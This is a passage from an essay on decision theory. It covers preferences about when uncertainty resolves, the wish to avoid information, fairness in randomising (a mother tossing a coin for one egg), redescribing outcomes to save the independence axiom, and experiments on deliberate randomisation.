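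The table also shows how much value she loses by waiting. If the coin that decides between Ecuador and the laptop landed today, she would prepare only on heads, and the toss would be worth (10 + 6)/2 = 8 instead of 7. The difference of 1 is the instrumental value of learning the result early. Early news about the other toss would be worth nothing to her, because she would prepare for a trip either way.

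The post's author objected that if an outcome includes everything that happens to Hana, it includes her memory of the options she turned down. No outcome could then appear in two different choices, so independence would never apply. A commenter answered with a comparison to geometry, which is useful even though no desk has a perfectly straight edge. People's memories of what they turned down usually affect their satisfaction very little, so we can ignore them. But if the gap between the choice and the draw is long, we should include what people do during it in the outcome.

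### Whether being unsure can be part of an outcome

That rule covers what Hana does while she waits, but not how waiting feels. Suppose she has nothing to prepare and hates not knowing. One commenter held that von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework does not allow an agent's own state of knowledge to be part of an outcome. The commenter added that if agents could have preferences about all their own decisions, there would be no theorem about rationality left. Another found this too restrictive. If Hana may care whether her sister spends two months worrying, it seems she may care about her own worrying too.

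Both commenters are partly right. The two months of worry happen to Hana, and a utility function can include them just as it can include a toothache. But the theorem also requires preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, including sure things, which give one outcome with certainty. An outcome that includes the worry also includes part of the lottery. "Iceland, after two months of even odds between Iceland and Ecuador" therefore cannot be a sure thing, because someone who was certain to get it would not have had even odds.

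### Wanting to know when nothing depends on it

Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, use the example of a promotion to distinguish instrumental from intrinsic reasons for wanting to know early. A worker may receive a large pay rise in several years. If she learns now that she will get it, she can spend more immediately by saving less or borrowing, so her reason for wanting to know is instrumental. If she has no savings and cannot borrow, the news does not change what she can buy today. If she still wants to know, her preference appears to be intrinsic.

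A person who prefers early news may only appear to dislike uncertainty for itself, because she could be taking an action that an observer cannot see, such as choosing furniture to suit her future income or preparing herself for disappointment. Ergin and Sarver prove that any preference for early news that satisfies their other axioms can be described as the result of a hidden action. Each action has a cost and suits some results better than others, and the person picks the best one given what she knows at the time. Hana's preparations fit this description. An observer who saw only the prizes would find that she values the toss with the laptop more when it happens today, and might conclude that she dislikes uncertainty for itself.

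A wish for *late* news is harder to explain away, because someone who gets the news early could ignore it and prepare as before. *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory* (Pope and Selten, 2010) gives the example of a $2 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million. The ticket's main benefit may be the hope of winning, and the buyer may want that hope to last as long as possible. Early news would end it, and no preparation could replace it.

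### Independence at each date

David Kreps and Evan Porteus built the standard model of such preferences in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978). Agents in the model distinguish between lotteries by when the uncertainty resolves. The model keeps independence at each date but drops the reduction assumption, so it can matter whether chance operates in one stage or two.

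With two dates, today's news leaves the agent holding some lottery L that will resolve later. The value of the whole prospect is

V = Σ P(L) · h(EU(L)),

where P(L) is the chance of ending up with L after today's news, EU(L) is its expected utility, and h is an increasing function. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Hana receives $100 next month, her utility for money is its square root, and h(t) = t². The value of a sure sum is then the sum itself, so we can read every value in dollars.

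- If she hears the result next month, she holds an even chance of $100 until then. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and its value is 5² = $25.
- If she hears the result today, she holds either a sure $100 or nothing. The value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = $50.
- If a hint today moves her chance to 75% or 25%, with equal probability, the two lotteries are worth 7.5² = $56.25 and 2.5² = $6.25. The value is their average, $31.25.

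Hana values immediate news at $25, even though hearing sooner changes neither her chance of winning nor the date of payment. She is neutral about risks that resolve today and cautious about those that resolve next month. If we swap the two functions, so that utility equals money and h is the square root, she becomes cautious about today's risks and neutral about later ones. She would then value the toss at $25 if she heard today and $50 if she heard next month.

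In general, a person with a convex h prefers early news, a person with a concave h prefers late news, and a linear h gives expected utility. Hana compares expected utilities for lotteries that resolve next month, and averages the values h(EU(L)) for draws today. In both cases, a common third lottery adds the same amount to each side, so independence holds at both dates. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) calls this rule a generalisation of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

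Pope and Selten object that timing should matter less and less as one result becomes nearly certain, and argue that the model cannot allow this unless timing never matters at all. Their proof assumes that an option's value is the plain average of the values of its results, each tied to the date on which the agent learns it. The formula above violates this assumption for late news, because it applies h after taking the average. Early news is worth 99 cents to Hana when her chance of $100 is 99%, but only about 10 cents when it is 99.9%. The objection therefore does not affect this version of the model.

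A more serious question is what Hana gets for her $25. If a month of not knowing is unpleasant, that should be counted as part of the outcomes, as Wakker said about dread. If it isn't unpleasant and she has no plans to make, it is hard to see why she should pay. A defender could answer that people may reasonably want to know how their lives will go, even if knowing doesn't make them feel better, just as they may want their friends to be sincere.

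Economists often use the model for a different reason. They want to vary caution about risk separately from the wish for steady spending from year to year, but the usual formula for choices over time describes both with one curve. According to *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026), standard models cannot in general combine this separation with consistent planning and indifference to when the outcome is learned. A preference about timing can therefore enter a model of the stock market as a side effect, without any evidence that investors have it.

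### All at once or bit by bit

An anxious student may want an exam grade as soon as possible, but would rather wait than receive the marks question by question. Dillenberger (2010) uses this example in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* to separate when news arrives from how many pieces it arrives in. In the paper's model, agents do not care when they learn a result, provided they learn it all at once. They value a two-stage lottery by replacing each second-stage lottery with the sure sum that is exactly as good, then applying the same rule to the first stage.

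Dillenberger proves that such agents always prefer to receive news all at once if and only if they satisfy negative certainty independence, a weakened form of independence. Under this axiom, if a gamble is at least as good as a sure prize, it must remain at least as good when both are mixed with the same third lottery. Mixing can therefore reduce the sure prize's appeal relative to the gamble, but not increase it.

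This condition allows a common version of the Allais choices. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky with 95 subjects, 80% chose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The condition rules out only the opposite pair of choices, which is much rarer. In a replication of Allais's own questions, 119 of 236 subjects violated expected utility, only 16 of them in the opposite direction. Dillenberger acknowledges that the condition does not fit choices between losses, where the usual pattern reverses.

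The same numbers show how the two attitudes are connected. Suppose someone with the common pattern finds an 80% chance of 4,000 exactly as good as a sure 2,900. A first draw gives them a 25% chance of playing that gamble and otherwise nothing. If they hear the result of each draw, they value the gamble at 2,900, so the whole prospect is as good to them as a 25% chance of 2,900. If they hear only the final result, they have a 20% chance of 4,000. They prefer this to a 25% chance of 3,000, and so to a 25% chance of 2,900, which means that hearing the result of the first draw makes the prospect worse for them.

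In Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, learning the result of a gamble in stages can lower its value. Suppose utility equals money, and results below a gamble's overall value count double. A coin toss for $100 is then worth $33.33. If a hint first moves the chance of winning to 75% or 25%, the two remaining gambles are worth $60 and $14.29, and an even chance of those sums is worth $29.52. The value falls because the hint adds another opportunity for disappointment. Dillenberger shows that for a broad class of preferences, dividing the news into enough stages can bring the value of any lottery arbitrarily close to that of its worst prize.

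A person can make the Allais choices without always wanting to hear the news all at once. Vera values a 71% chance of 5 million at about 1, the same as a sure million. If a coin toss decides which of these she gets, the prospect is worth 1 to her when she hears the result of the toss first, but about 0.85 when she hears only the final prize. She prefers the news in two stages here because her rule violates betweenness. Dillenberger proves that rank-dependent agents satisfy negative certainty independence only if they maximise expected utility.

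Studies of investors give some support to the idea that frequent news discourages risk-taking. Dillenberger cites an experiment by Bellemare and three co-authors in which all subjects had to keep their investment fixed for three periods. Some subjects heard the result of each draw, and others heard only their final earnings. Those who heard each result invested significantly less, although they could not change their investment in response.

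### Preferring never to find out

Some uncertainty may never be resolved. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age. If one parent has it, each child has a 50% chance of developing it. A prenatal test can tell the parents whether their child will develop the disease, but many decline it, and they may die before the child would show symptoms. *The value of useless information* (Alaoui 2012) treats this choice as a preference for permanent ignorance. Someone who refuses a test for their own risk, by contrast, will eventually find out.

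The example mixes a wish not to know with other considerations. The result could affect whether the parents continue the pregnancy and how they raise the child, and they may fear that other people will treat the child differently. If they decline to learn the result mainly because they do not want to know, that wish must outweigh any use they could make of it.

Labelling the outcomes "in doubt" or "not in doubt" will not represent such a preference. Alaoui's argument for this is relevant to the dispute in the LessWrong thread. Suppose a cook will never learn whether the omelette served to some guests was good. If the cook is certain that it was good, there is no doubt, so "good, in doubt" must have the same utility as "good, not in doubt". The same is true of a bad omelette. Remaining in doubt therefore has the same expected utility as finding out, whatever the chance that the omelette was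 good.

If doubt had the same fixed value whenever it existed, a one-in-a-million doubt would matter as much as a fifty-fifty one. This is the same sudden jump that made Felix's bonus for gambling hard to defend. Including the degree of doubt in the outcome would again make the lottery part of its own prizes.

Alaoui instead lets a prize be either an outcome the agent will observe or a lottery whose result they will never learn. Independence applies to this larger set of prizes, and an unobserved lottery with only one possible outcome is as good as that outcome. In the simplest version, the agent uses one utility function, v, to find the sure outcome that is as good as the unobserved lottery, and another, u, to evaluate that outcome alongside the observed ones.

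Suppose a child will stay healthy until age 40 with the disease or 80 without it, u is the square root of that age, and v is the age itself. For the parents, taking the test is as good as knowing that the child will stay healthy until about 58, while never finding out is as good as knowing that the child will stay healthy until 60, so they decline the test. More generally, people with such preferences avoid finding out if they are more cautious about results they will see than about results they won't see.

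Such people may even harm their own prospects to avoid learning about themselves. In another of Alaoui's examples, a person has an even chance of being talented. If they are, they win $100 with a probability equal to their effort, which ranges from 0 to 1 and which they don't mind exerting. If they are not, they never win. Full effort would therefore reveal whether they are talented. Suppose talent counts as 1 and its absence as 0, and the person values their talent at 400 times its square root. If they don't learn whether they are talented, they apply the same formula to the average, given what they know. Their best effort is then two-thirds. They give up about $17 of expected winnings because they learn less from failing after partial effort than after full effort.

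Attitudes to ignorance can also change over time. A man who does not want to know whether he is his child's biological father may expect to become curious later, and so pay to have the letter with the test result destroyed. Like Vera, he pays to keep information from his future self, but he expects his curiosity to change, not his choice between gambles.

Alaoui also applies the model to an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang. Subjects chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. Of 19 subjects, 14 chose the equal split. In another version, a coin toss had already determined which option gave the stranger $5 and which gave $1, and subjects could see the result for free. Of 32 subjects, 14 did not look, and 12 of these took the $6. In the 16 cases where the payoffs matched the first version, only 6 subjects chose the equal split.

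People would behave this way if they preferred not to know how they had affected a stranger, but also if they wanted an excuse for taking the extra dollar. The information was also useful to anyone who wanted to be generous, so the experiment cannot show what people do when knowing would not affect their choice.

### Experiments with news that nobody can use

*The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2024) tested a case in which people could not act on what they learned. In the experiment, 125 students at the University of Maryland chose one of three boxes on a screen. In some rounds one box contained $10, and in others two did. The students then decided whether the computer should open their own box first or last, with a minute between boxes. Opening it first told them immediately whether they had won, while opening it last let them learn gradually from the other boxes.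 Everyone stayed for the full two minutes. To measure how strongly the students cared about the order, the experimenters also offered them between 1 and 50 cents to accept the opposite one.

With one prize, most students preferred to learn gradually, by having another box opened before their own. If that box held the prize, they had lost. If it was empty, their chance of winning rose from one-third to one-half. With two prizes, they were more inclined to have their own box opened first. Opening another box first would then either reveal that they had won or lower their chance from two-thirds to one-half.

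The Kreps–Porteus model cannot explain this difference. Let winning have utility 1 and losing 0, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. With one prize, immediate news is worth 1/3 and gradual news is worth 2/3 × h(½). With two, the values are 2/3 and 1/3 + 2/3 × h(½). In both cases, gradual news is better exactly when h(½) is greater than ½, so a person who prefers it in one case must prefer it in the other. Dillenberger's agents would not prefer gradual news in either case. Theories of suspense and surprise also fail to explain the difference, because their predictions depend only on how far beliefs move, and the movements in one case mirror those in the other.

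Gul and colleagues suggest that people give special weight to the best and worst moments while waiting. With one prize, gradual news raises some losers' chance of winning to one-half before they lose, whereas it would otherwise never have exceeded one-third. With two prizes, gradual news lowers some winners' chance to one-half before they win, whereas it would otherwise never have fallen below two-thirds. Their explanation belongs to a wider family of theories in which beliefs themselves affect utility. Dillenberger and Raymond (2019), in *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences*, derive several of these theories by weakening independence.

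Other experiments have found conflicting preferences. Gul and colleagues report one by Zimmermann in which subjects won if the sum of three dice was high enough. Of the subjects, 45% wanted all three dice rolled on the first day, 31% wanted one rolled each day, and 24% wanted all three rolled on the third day. In a study by Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, subjects with an even chance of winning generally preferred news that could confirm a win but not a loss, the opposite of what the Maryland students liked best.

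*Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity* (Zarate-Pina, 2021) reports an online experiment with students. When the students knew the probabilities, most of them had a strict preference against gradual news, whether their chance of winning was low, medium or high. When they did not know the probabilities and were unlikely to win, most of them preferred gradual news.

An agent who cares only about the final prize would be indifferent in all these experiments, so a strict preference shows that something else matters to the subjects. But the preferred schedule changes with the number of prizes and the design of the task, so the results give little support to any single function h as a description of how people feel about waiting. The stakes were also small, and a student who enjoys two minutes of suspense over $10 may feel differently about waiting two months for a medical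 result.

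## The mother who tosses a coin between two children

The Maryland students cared about how they would learn a result, but people can also care about how it comes about. Ruth has one chocolate egg, which she cannot divide, and two children, Ada and Ben, who want it equally. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either child. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, tells a similar story about a mother with a single treat.

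No utility function fits Ruth's preference for the coin toss. If the two outcomes are equally good, we can give each a utility of 1, and the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as giving the egg to either child. Even if she had a favourite, the toss could not be better than giving the egg to that child, because an average of two numbers is never higher than the larger one. Her preference also violates independence. Ruth is indifferent between giving the egg to Ada and giving it to Ben. If we mix each option evenly with giving it to Ben, the first becomes the coin toss and the second is still a gift to Ben, so by independence she should be indifferent between the toss and giving the egg to Ben.

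The theories built for the Allais choices do not allow Ruth's preference for the toss. Betweenness rules it out directly. Buchak's rule gives the toss the same value as either gift, whatever the risk function, because Ruth is certain to get an equally good outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, trace the conflict to State Dominance, a widely accepted condition under which two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes in every state of the world.

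Before Machina, Diamond (1967) used a similar story in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* to object to a theorem that Harsanyi had published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the expected utility axioms, and that society is indifferent whenever everyone is. Harsanyi showed that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the egg is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the expected sum is 1 whether Ruth gives it to Ada, gives it to Ben or tosses a coin.

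Diamond accepted independence for a person's own choices but not for society's, because society may also care about the process. Ruth's choice does not clearly belong to either category, because she is one person deciding but her decision affects two people with equal claims.

### Asking for a second toss

Suppose the coin picks Ada. In Machina's story, the losing child points out that their mother prefers a toss to giving the other child the egg, and asks her to toss again. If Ruth considers only what can still happen, Ben would be right to say the same. But she would then have to toss again after every result, and could never give the egg to either child. Machina's mother refuses because the losing child has already had a chance.

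Ruth's answer depends on a toss that is over, much as resolute Vera's choice depended on tickets that nobody drew. It was hard to see why Vera should care about those tickets if she wanted only a good result for herself. Ruth has a reason to care about the toss, because she wanted each child to have an equal chance. Tossing again whenever Ada wins the first toss would raise Ben's overall chance to 50% + 25% = 75%.

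Bradley and Stefánsson argue that people who care about chances in this way may reject two of the conditions behind Hammond's theorem. They need not consider only what can still happen when they choose, or treat a plan as equivalent to a single choice with the same possible results. Such people can still carry out their plans, so departing from expected utility does not show that they are irrational.

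### A fair win as a different outcome

Defenders of expected utility also reply that "Ada gets the egg" is too coarse to be an outcome, because it leaves out whether a fair toss decided who got the egg, which Ruth cares about. If "Ada gets the egg after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the egg after a fair toss" each have a utility of 1.2, and the same results without a toss each have a utility of 1, then the toss has an expected utility of 1.2 and Ruth should choose it.

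The description has to include how fair the toss was. A coin that favours Ada nine times out of ten is hardly better than a gift to Ada. If Ada's chance is p, we could give either result a utility of 1 + 0.8p(1 − p). This is 1.2 for a fair coin, 1.072 for the biased one and 1 when the result is certain, without the sudden jump in Felix's bonus for gambling. The formula also predicts that, if a broken egg has a utility of 0, Ruth should accept up to a one-in-six chance of breaking it in order to hold a fair toss.

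This looks like an honest description of what Ruth wants, but the same method works for preferences that nobody would defend. It works for any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that we can express by a number V(L) for each lottery L. We describe each prize x in L as "x, won in lottery L" and give it the utility V(L). Every prize in L then has the same utility, so the expected utility of L is V(L).

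Someone who would rather have a 10% chance of a bicycle than a 90% chance now counts as an expected utility maximiser. If we also add the rejected options to the descriptions, we can excuse cyclic preferences like Maurice's. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) quote Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that, without some constraint, the theory becomes empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it.

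### Lotteries that cannot exist

Like Hana's two months of worry, the outcome "Ada gets the egg after a fair toss" cannot be guaranteed, because a toss that Ada is certain to win is not fair. So we cannot find its utility by comparing a guaranteed prize with gambles, as we did for Nora's watch.

Ruth can only face lotteries in which a fair win for Ada and a fair win for Ben are equally likely. If there is a 60% chance that she holds a toss, each fair win has a probability of 30%. We can therefore infer the sum of the two utilities from her choices, but not each utility separately. Utilities of 1.2 and 1.2 fit every choice she could make, and so do 1.5 and 0.9. Under the theorem, the utility function is unique up to scale and starting point, but that holds here only if Ruth has preferences about impossible lotteries.

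She might have such preferences, just as people have opinions about events in novels, but it is hard to say what would make them right or wrong. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids this problem because it does not need such preferences. In his theory, the agent ranks propositions, such as "Ada wins a fair toss", but does not have to rank every combination of outcomes and probabilities. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) examines a 2017 book by Richard Bradley that works within this theory and largely endorses redescription.

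### Broome's test

The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by treating two results as separate outcomes if and only if a difference between them gives someone a rational ground for preferring one.

Ruth passes this test if it is rational to care about treating one's children fairly. The person who prefers a 10% chance of a bicycle fails it, because "a bicycle, won at long odds" is no better than any other bicycle. Broome defends transitivity in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a buyer who compares one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty, and ends up with cyclic preferences. Broome replies that the comparison either changes something about the car that matters, which should then be part of its description, or changes nothing and should not affect how good the car is.

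Broome's test gives the axioms content again, but we can no longer apply them without deciding which preferences are rational. Someone who thinks that no preference is irrational in itself must count every difference as a difference in outcome, so the axioms still forbid nothing. Baccelli and Mongin note that most decision theorists study only whether an agent's preferences fit together, and leave open whether the agent has good reason for them. Broome's test needs an answer to both questions to exclude anything.

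James Dreier raised a different objection. A good reason we find for a strange set of choices may not be the agent's own. If Ruth tosses a coin because she enjoys watching it spin, fairness does not explain her choice. Dreier would instead distinguish outcomes only when the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best available test but point out that it is hard to apply. We can ask Ruth whether she cares about fairness, and she will probably say yes. It is much less clear how someone who makes the Allais choices would answer if asked whether winning nothing on one ticket is a different outcome in two different gambles.

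In two 2022 experiments, Cohen and co-authors tested whether people distinguish outcomes in this way. They told participants the probability of winning an item and asked how much they wanted to win it. The answers depended on the probability in both experiments, even after the researchers removed three people whose ratings were 5 to 13 times higher when the probability was high. They take this as evidence for redescription over theories that change the expected utility rule. The ratings support the idea that people care about a prize together with the chance of winning it. But some participants may have misunderstood the unusual question, and the ratings do not show that caring in this way is rational.

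### When redescription rescues an axiom

Baccelli and Mongin think tests like Broome's don't address the main problems. Even a sensible redescription may rescue an axiom only by making it irrelevant. Their simplest example comes from Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes the middle slice when there are three slices of cake, and the smallest when the largest is gone. This violates the rule that removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice. If we redescribe the slices as "second-largest" and "largest", the two choices no longer involve the same options, so the rule does not apply. Baccelli and Mongin want the rule, when applied to the new descriptions, to *require* the puzzling choice given the agent's other preferences.

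Their second complaint is that redescriptions are often incomplete. The usual defence of the Allais choices counts regret only when someone turns down a sure million and then wins nothing on ticket 1. But someone who takes the sure million may also feel regret if the draw shows that the gamble would have paid 5 million. Once we include regret wherever it could occur, tickets 1–11 produce the same regrets in both Allais choices, and tickets 12–100 produce none. Regret therefore cannot explain why people choose differently in the two, at least when a single draw settles both options.

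Disappointment does better, because it compares a result with what the same gamble could have paid on other tickets. The 99% gamble pays 1.39 million on average and the 10% gamble pays half a million, so winning nothing is more disappointing after the 99% gamble. Baccelli and Mongin mistakenly say that an agent who feels disappointment and judges each gamble by its worst result makes both Allais choices. In the second choice, both gambles can pay nothing. Winning nothing is more disappointing after the 10% gamble than after the 11% gamble, which pays only 0.11 million on average, so the agent they describe would choose the 11% gamble.

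Their point still holds if the agent averages over all the results. Suppose that nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and x, and that disappointment lowers utility by 5 only when a prize falls more than half a million short of the gamble's average. The 99% gamble is then worth 0.1x + 0.89 − 0.05, which is less than the 1 from a certain million when x is below 1.6. The 10% gamble is better than the 11% gamble when x is above 1.1. The agent therefore makes the Allais choices when x is between 1.1 and 1.6.

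Baccelli and Mongin argue that this creates a dilemma. A theory of regret that compares the options ticket by ticket keeps the axiom but cannot produce the Allais choices. A theory of disappointment produces them, but violates the axiom because a prize's value depends on the other tickets. Redescription works better in their third case, bets with unknown probabilities, but there it redescribes the whole problem as well as the outcomes.

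The second half of the dilemma depends on where we apply the axiom. The disappointed agent violates independence when the gambles are on sums of money, but maximises expected utility when the outcomes include the disappointment, as in "nothing, with great disappointment" and "nothing, with little disappointment". In response to Baccelli and Mongin, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he would keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. He cites Pettigrew, who showed that Buchak's theory can take this form.

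For example, Vera's rule values the 99% gamble at 0.9901, while its expected utility is 0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.09. If we subtract 0.0999 from the utility of each result when it comes from this gamble, the expected utility is also 0.9901. We can adjust the utilities for every other gamble in the same way, which makes Vera an expected utility maximiser with an unusual utility function.

Without limits on the adjustments, this is the same trick that was used to excuse the person who prefers a smaller chance of a bicycle. Here, though, the adjustments must follow a formula. If we allow only those that match Buchak's rule, the redescribed theory permits exactly the same preferences as Buchak's and is no emptier. The remaining disagreement is about what utility measures. Pettigrew lets it include the risks that led to a prize, whereas Buchak uses it to measure only how good the prize is. Schwarz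 accepts that the narrower notion may be more convenient for some purposes, and regrets that people call both projects "expected utility theory".

This does not show that Vera is rational. A gambler who hates risk can now say that a million won in the 99% gamble is a worse outcome than a million received for certain. Under Broome's test, we still have to ask why it would be worse, since the money buys the same things either way.

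### Adding what would have happened

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, redescribe every outcome to include the option the agent chose, its result, and the result that each other option would have had. A doctor can then treat a death that a new drug caused as worse than one it merely failed to prevent.

In one of their examples, a judge can release people before trial or demand cash bail. Of those released, 1/6 would be rearrested, compared with 1/7 of those on bail. Suppose that whether a person would be rearrested if released is independent of whether they would be rearrested on bail. Bail then prevents a rearrest for 6 people in 42 and causes one for 5 in 42. A judge who thinks it twice as important to avoid causing a rearrest as to prevent one will choose release, since twice 5 is more than 6.

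Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had used the same numbers to argue that such utilities are absurd. In their version, an agent choosing between two rounds of Russian roulette prefers the one with the higher chance of death. Koch and colleagues reply that the utilities are absurd when applied to roulette but not when applied to bail.

Because the new outcomes are still outcomes, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to them. Koch and colleagues call the resulting function a counterfactual utility.

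The theory can reproduce the Allais pattern in Kahneman and Tversky's version, which has prizes of $3,000 and $4,000. Koch and colleagues use a formula from the economist David Bell:

U = y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)),

where y is what the agent gets, z is what the other option would have paid, and λ determines how quickly regret grows. With λ = 0.003, missing $3,000 costs about 8,100 units of regret, and missing $4,000 costs about 163,000.

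| Option | Average payment | Value with regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | 1,580 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | −23,664 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | −820 |

The agent takes the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. In the second choice, someone who takes the chance of $3,000 has a 15% risk of winning nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000, and this possibility outweighs everything else.

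These numbers depend on a separate draw for each option, as we would expect from Baccelli and Mongin's argument about regret. Suppose instead that 25 of 100 tickets pay $3,000 under one option, and 20 of those 25 tickets pay $4,000 under the other. The difference in value between the options is then exactly a quarter of the difference in the first choice, and the agent prefers the $3,000 option in both choices.

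Koch and colleagues restore independence on the larger set of outcomes in the way that Baccelli and Mongin call trivial. The second choice no longer comes from mixing both options in the first with the same third lottery, because the lottery mixed into one option now includes "chose the $3,000 option" and the lottery mixed into the other includes "chose the $4,000 option". The axiom therefore does not constrain this pair of choices. The theory still constrains the agent's choices overall, because a single utility function must fit all of them.

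Independence can still fail if we look only at the results people actually get, and so can transitivity. Suppose an agent just wants the option they choose to turn out better than the one they reject. Three lotteries each pay one of three sums with equal probability:

- the first pays $2, $4 or $9;
- the second pays $1, $6 or $8;
- the third pays $3, $5 or $7.

With separate draws, the first lottery beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9, so the agent's choices between pairs form a cycle. The larger set has no cycle, because "the first lottery, when the second was available" and "the first lottery, when the third was available" are different options. But a trader who offers the lotteries two at a time can still lead the agent around the cycle if the agent judges each trade separately.

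Ruth's preference fits this framework too, since utility may depend on which option the agent chose. She can value "tossed the coin, and Ada got the egg" at 1.2. But the theorem then requires her to rank a lottery in which she tosses the coin and Ada is certain to win. Koch and colleagues accept such cases deliberately. In their theory, people must evaluate even policies nobody could carry out, such as giving a drug to exactly the patients it would save, because these comparisons make the utility function unique.

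### Letting the toss be better

Scott Garrabrant takes the opposite course. He accepts that randomising can be strictly better than any of the options it chooses between, and gives up independence. His theory of geometric rationality assigns weights to several utility functions, calculates a lottery's expected value on each, and combines the results with a geometric mean:

V(L) = E_L[u₁]^w₁ × E_L[u₂]^w₂ × …,

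where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. If one function has all the weight, this is ordinary expected utility.

For Ruth, the two functions can represent the children. Suppose a child's utility is 1 with the egg and 0.25 without it, and the children have equal weight. Giving the egg to Ada is worth √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5. A coin toss gives each child an expected utility of 0.625, so it is worth 0.625. The toss ranks higher without any redescription because the rule averages over chances before combining the children's interests.

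Garrabrant's own example is a married couple deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. There is an 80% chance that the husband will get an important job in California, and they will move there if he does. The following utilities fit the story.

| | Wife | Husband |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Boston | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| California | 0.2 | 1 |

If California were not an option, Boston would be the better choice, worth 0.2 to Atlanta's 0.17. But a plan to live in California if possible and otherwise Atlanta is worth 0.425, while the same plan with Boston as the fallback is worth 0.410. The husband's expected utility is already high because of California, so the couple favour the wife if the job falls through. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses their preference.

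If the husband does not get the job, a trader might offer to move the couple to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant says that they would refuse, because they still take into account how well the husband would have done in California. This resolute approach protects them from the trader, but it is less clear whether it is fair to the husband. He had a real chance of getting the job, just as Ben had a real chance of winning the egg, but one chance at a job is a weak reason to live in the wrong city for the rest of his life.

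The rule also requires a zero point for each person's utilities, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not provide. Adding a constant to a person's utilities doesn't change how expected utility ranks the options, but it can change how a geometric mean ranks them. If we add 0.5 to each of the husband's utilities, Atlanta beats Boston even without California. Someone must therefore choose the zero points, and the couple might disagree about them.

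### Whether people prefer to randomise

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people ever randomise on purpose. Their subjects made many choices between lotteries, and one randomly selected choice determined their payment. In one part of the experiment, subjects answered the same question three times in a row, knowing in advance that they would. Choosing one lottery twice and the other once amounted to a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the first lottery.

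Seventy-one percent of the subjects gave different answers to at least one question that they saw three times in a row. Almost all of this variation was in questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Neither forgetfulness nor a change of mood can explain it, since the repetitions followed one another directly. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. Subjects who did so were also more likely to make choices like Allais's.

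People who maximise expected utility may vary their answers when they are indifferent, because they lose nothing by it. But the subjects could also pay a small fee for a coin toss between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once, which indifference cannot explain. In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization*, one option stayed the same while the other varied from row to row, and subjects could randomise in each row. Most of them did so in most of the questions, over very wide ranges. Indifference cannot explain this either, because someone who is indifferent between a lottery and one sum of money should not also be indifferent between the lottery and a much larger sum.

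Other experiments confirm the behaviour but disagree about its cause. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose any mixture from a range, and many preferred mixtures in ways inconsistent with expected utility. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the original result and found that task difficulty did not explain it. People randomised more when the important features of two lotteries conflicted, for example when one offered a better chance of the top prize and the other a lower risk of the worst. Adeney, however, designed an experiment to separate three explanations for choosing mixtures, and attributes most of the mixing to ordinary variability in people's choices. Gaps in preferences and a settled taste for mixing explained only a small share.

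Most of these subjects were choosing lotteries for themselves, so fairness was not their motive. Agranov and Ortoleva's *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022) reviews evidence that people who randomise in one kind of decision tend to do so in others, including decisions about how to treat other people. In a follow-up to the 2015 experiment, 42% of subjects varied their answers when they repeatedly chose how to divide money between other participants. In another study the paper describes, people could keep €7.50 and leave a stranger nothing, take €5 and give the stranger €5, or let a lottery decide between the two. About a third chose the lottery.

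That lottery is no fairer than an equal split, so some people probably wanted an excuse or wanted to avoid making the decision themselves. Dwenger and colleagues found that between 15% and 53% of their subjects chose lotteries between allocations, and attributed this to an aversion to responsibility. Ruth might have the same motive, since neither child can blame her for the way a coin lands. A biased coin could help to distinguish this motive from a wish to be fair. If she only wants to avoid responsibility, a coin that favours Ada nine times out of ten would serve nearly as well, provided somebody else had chosen it, but if she wants to be fair, she would look for a fairer coin.

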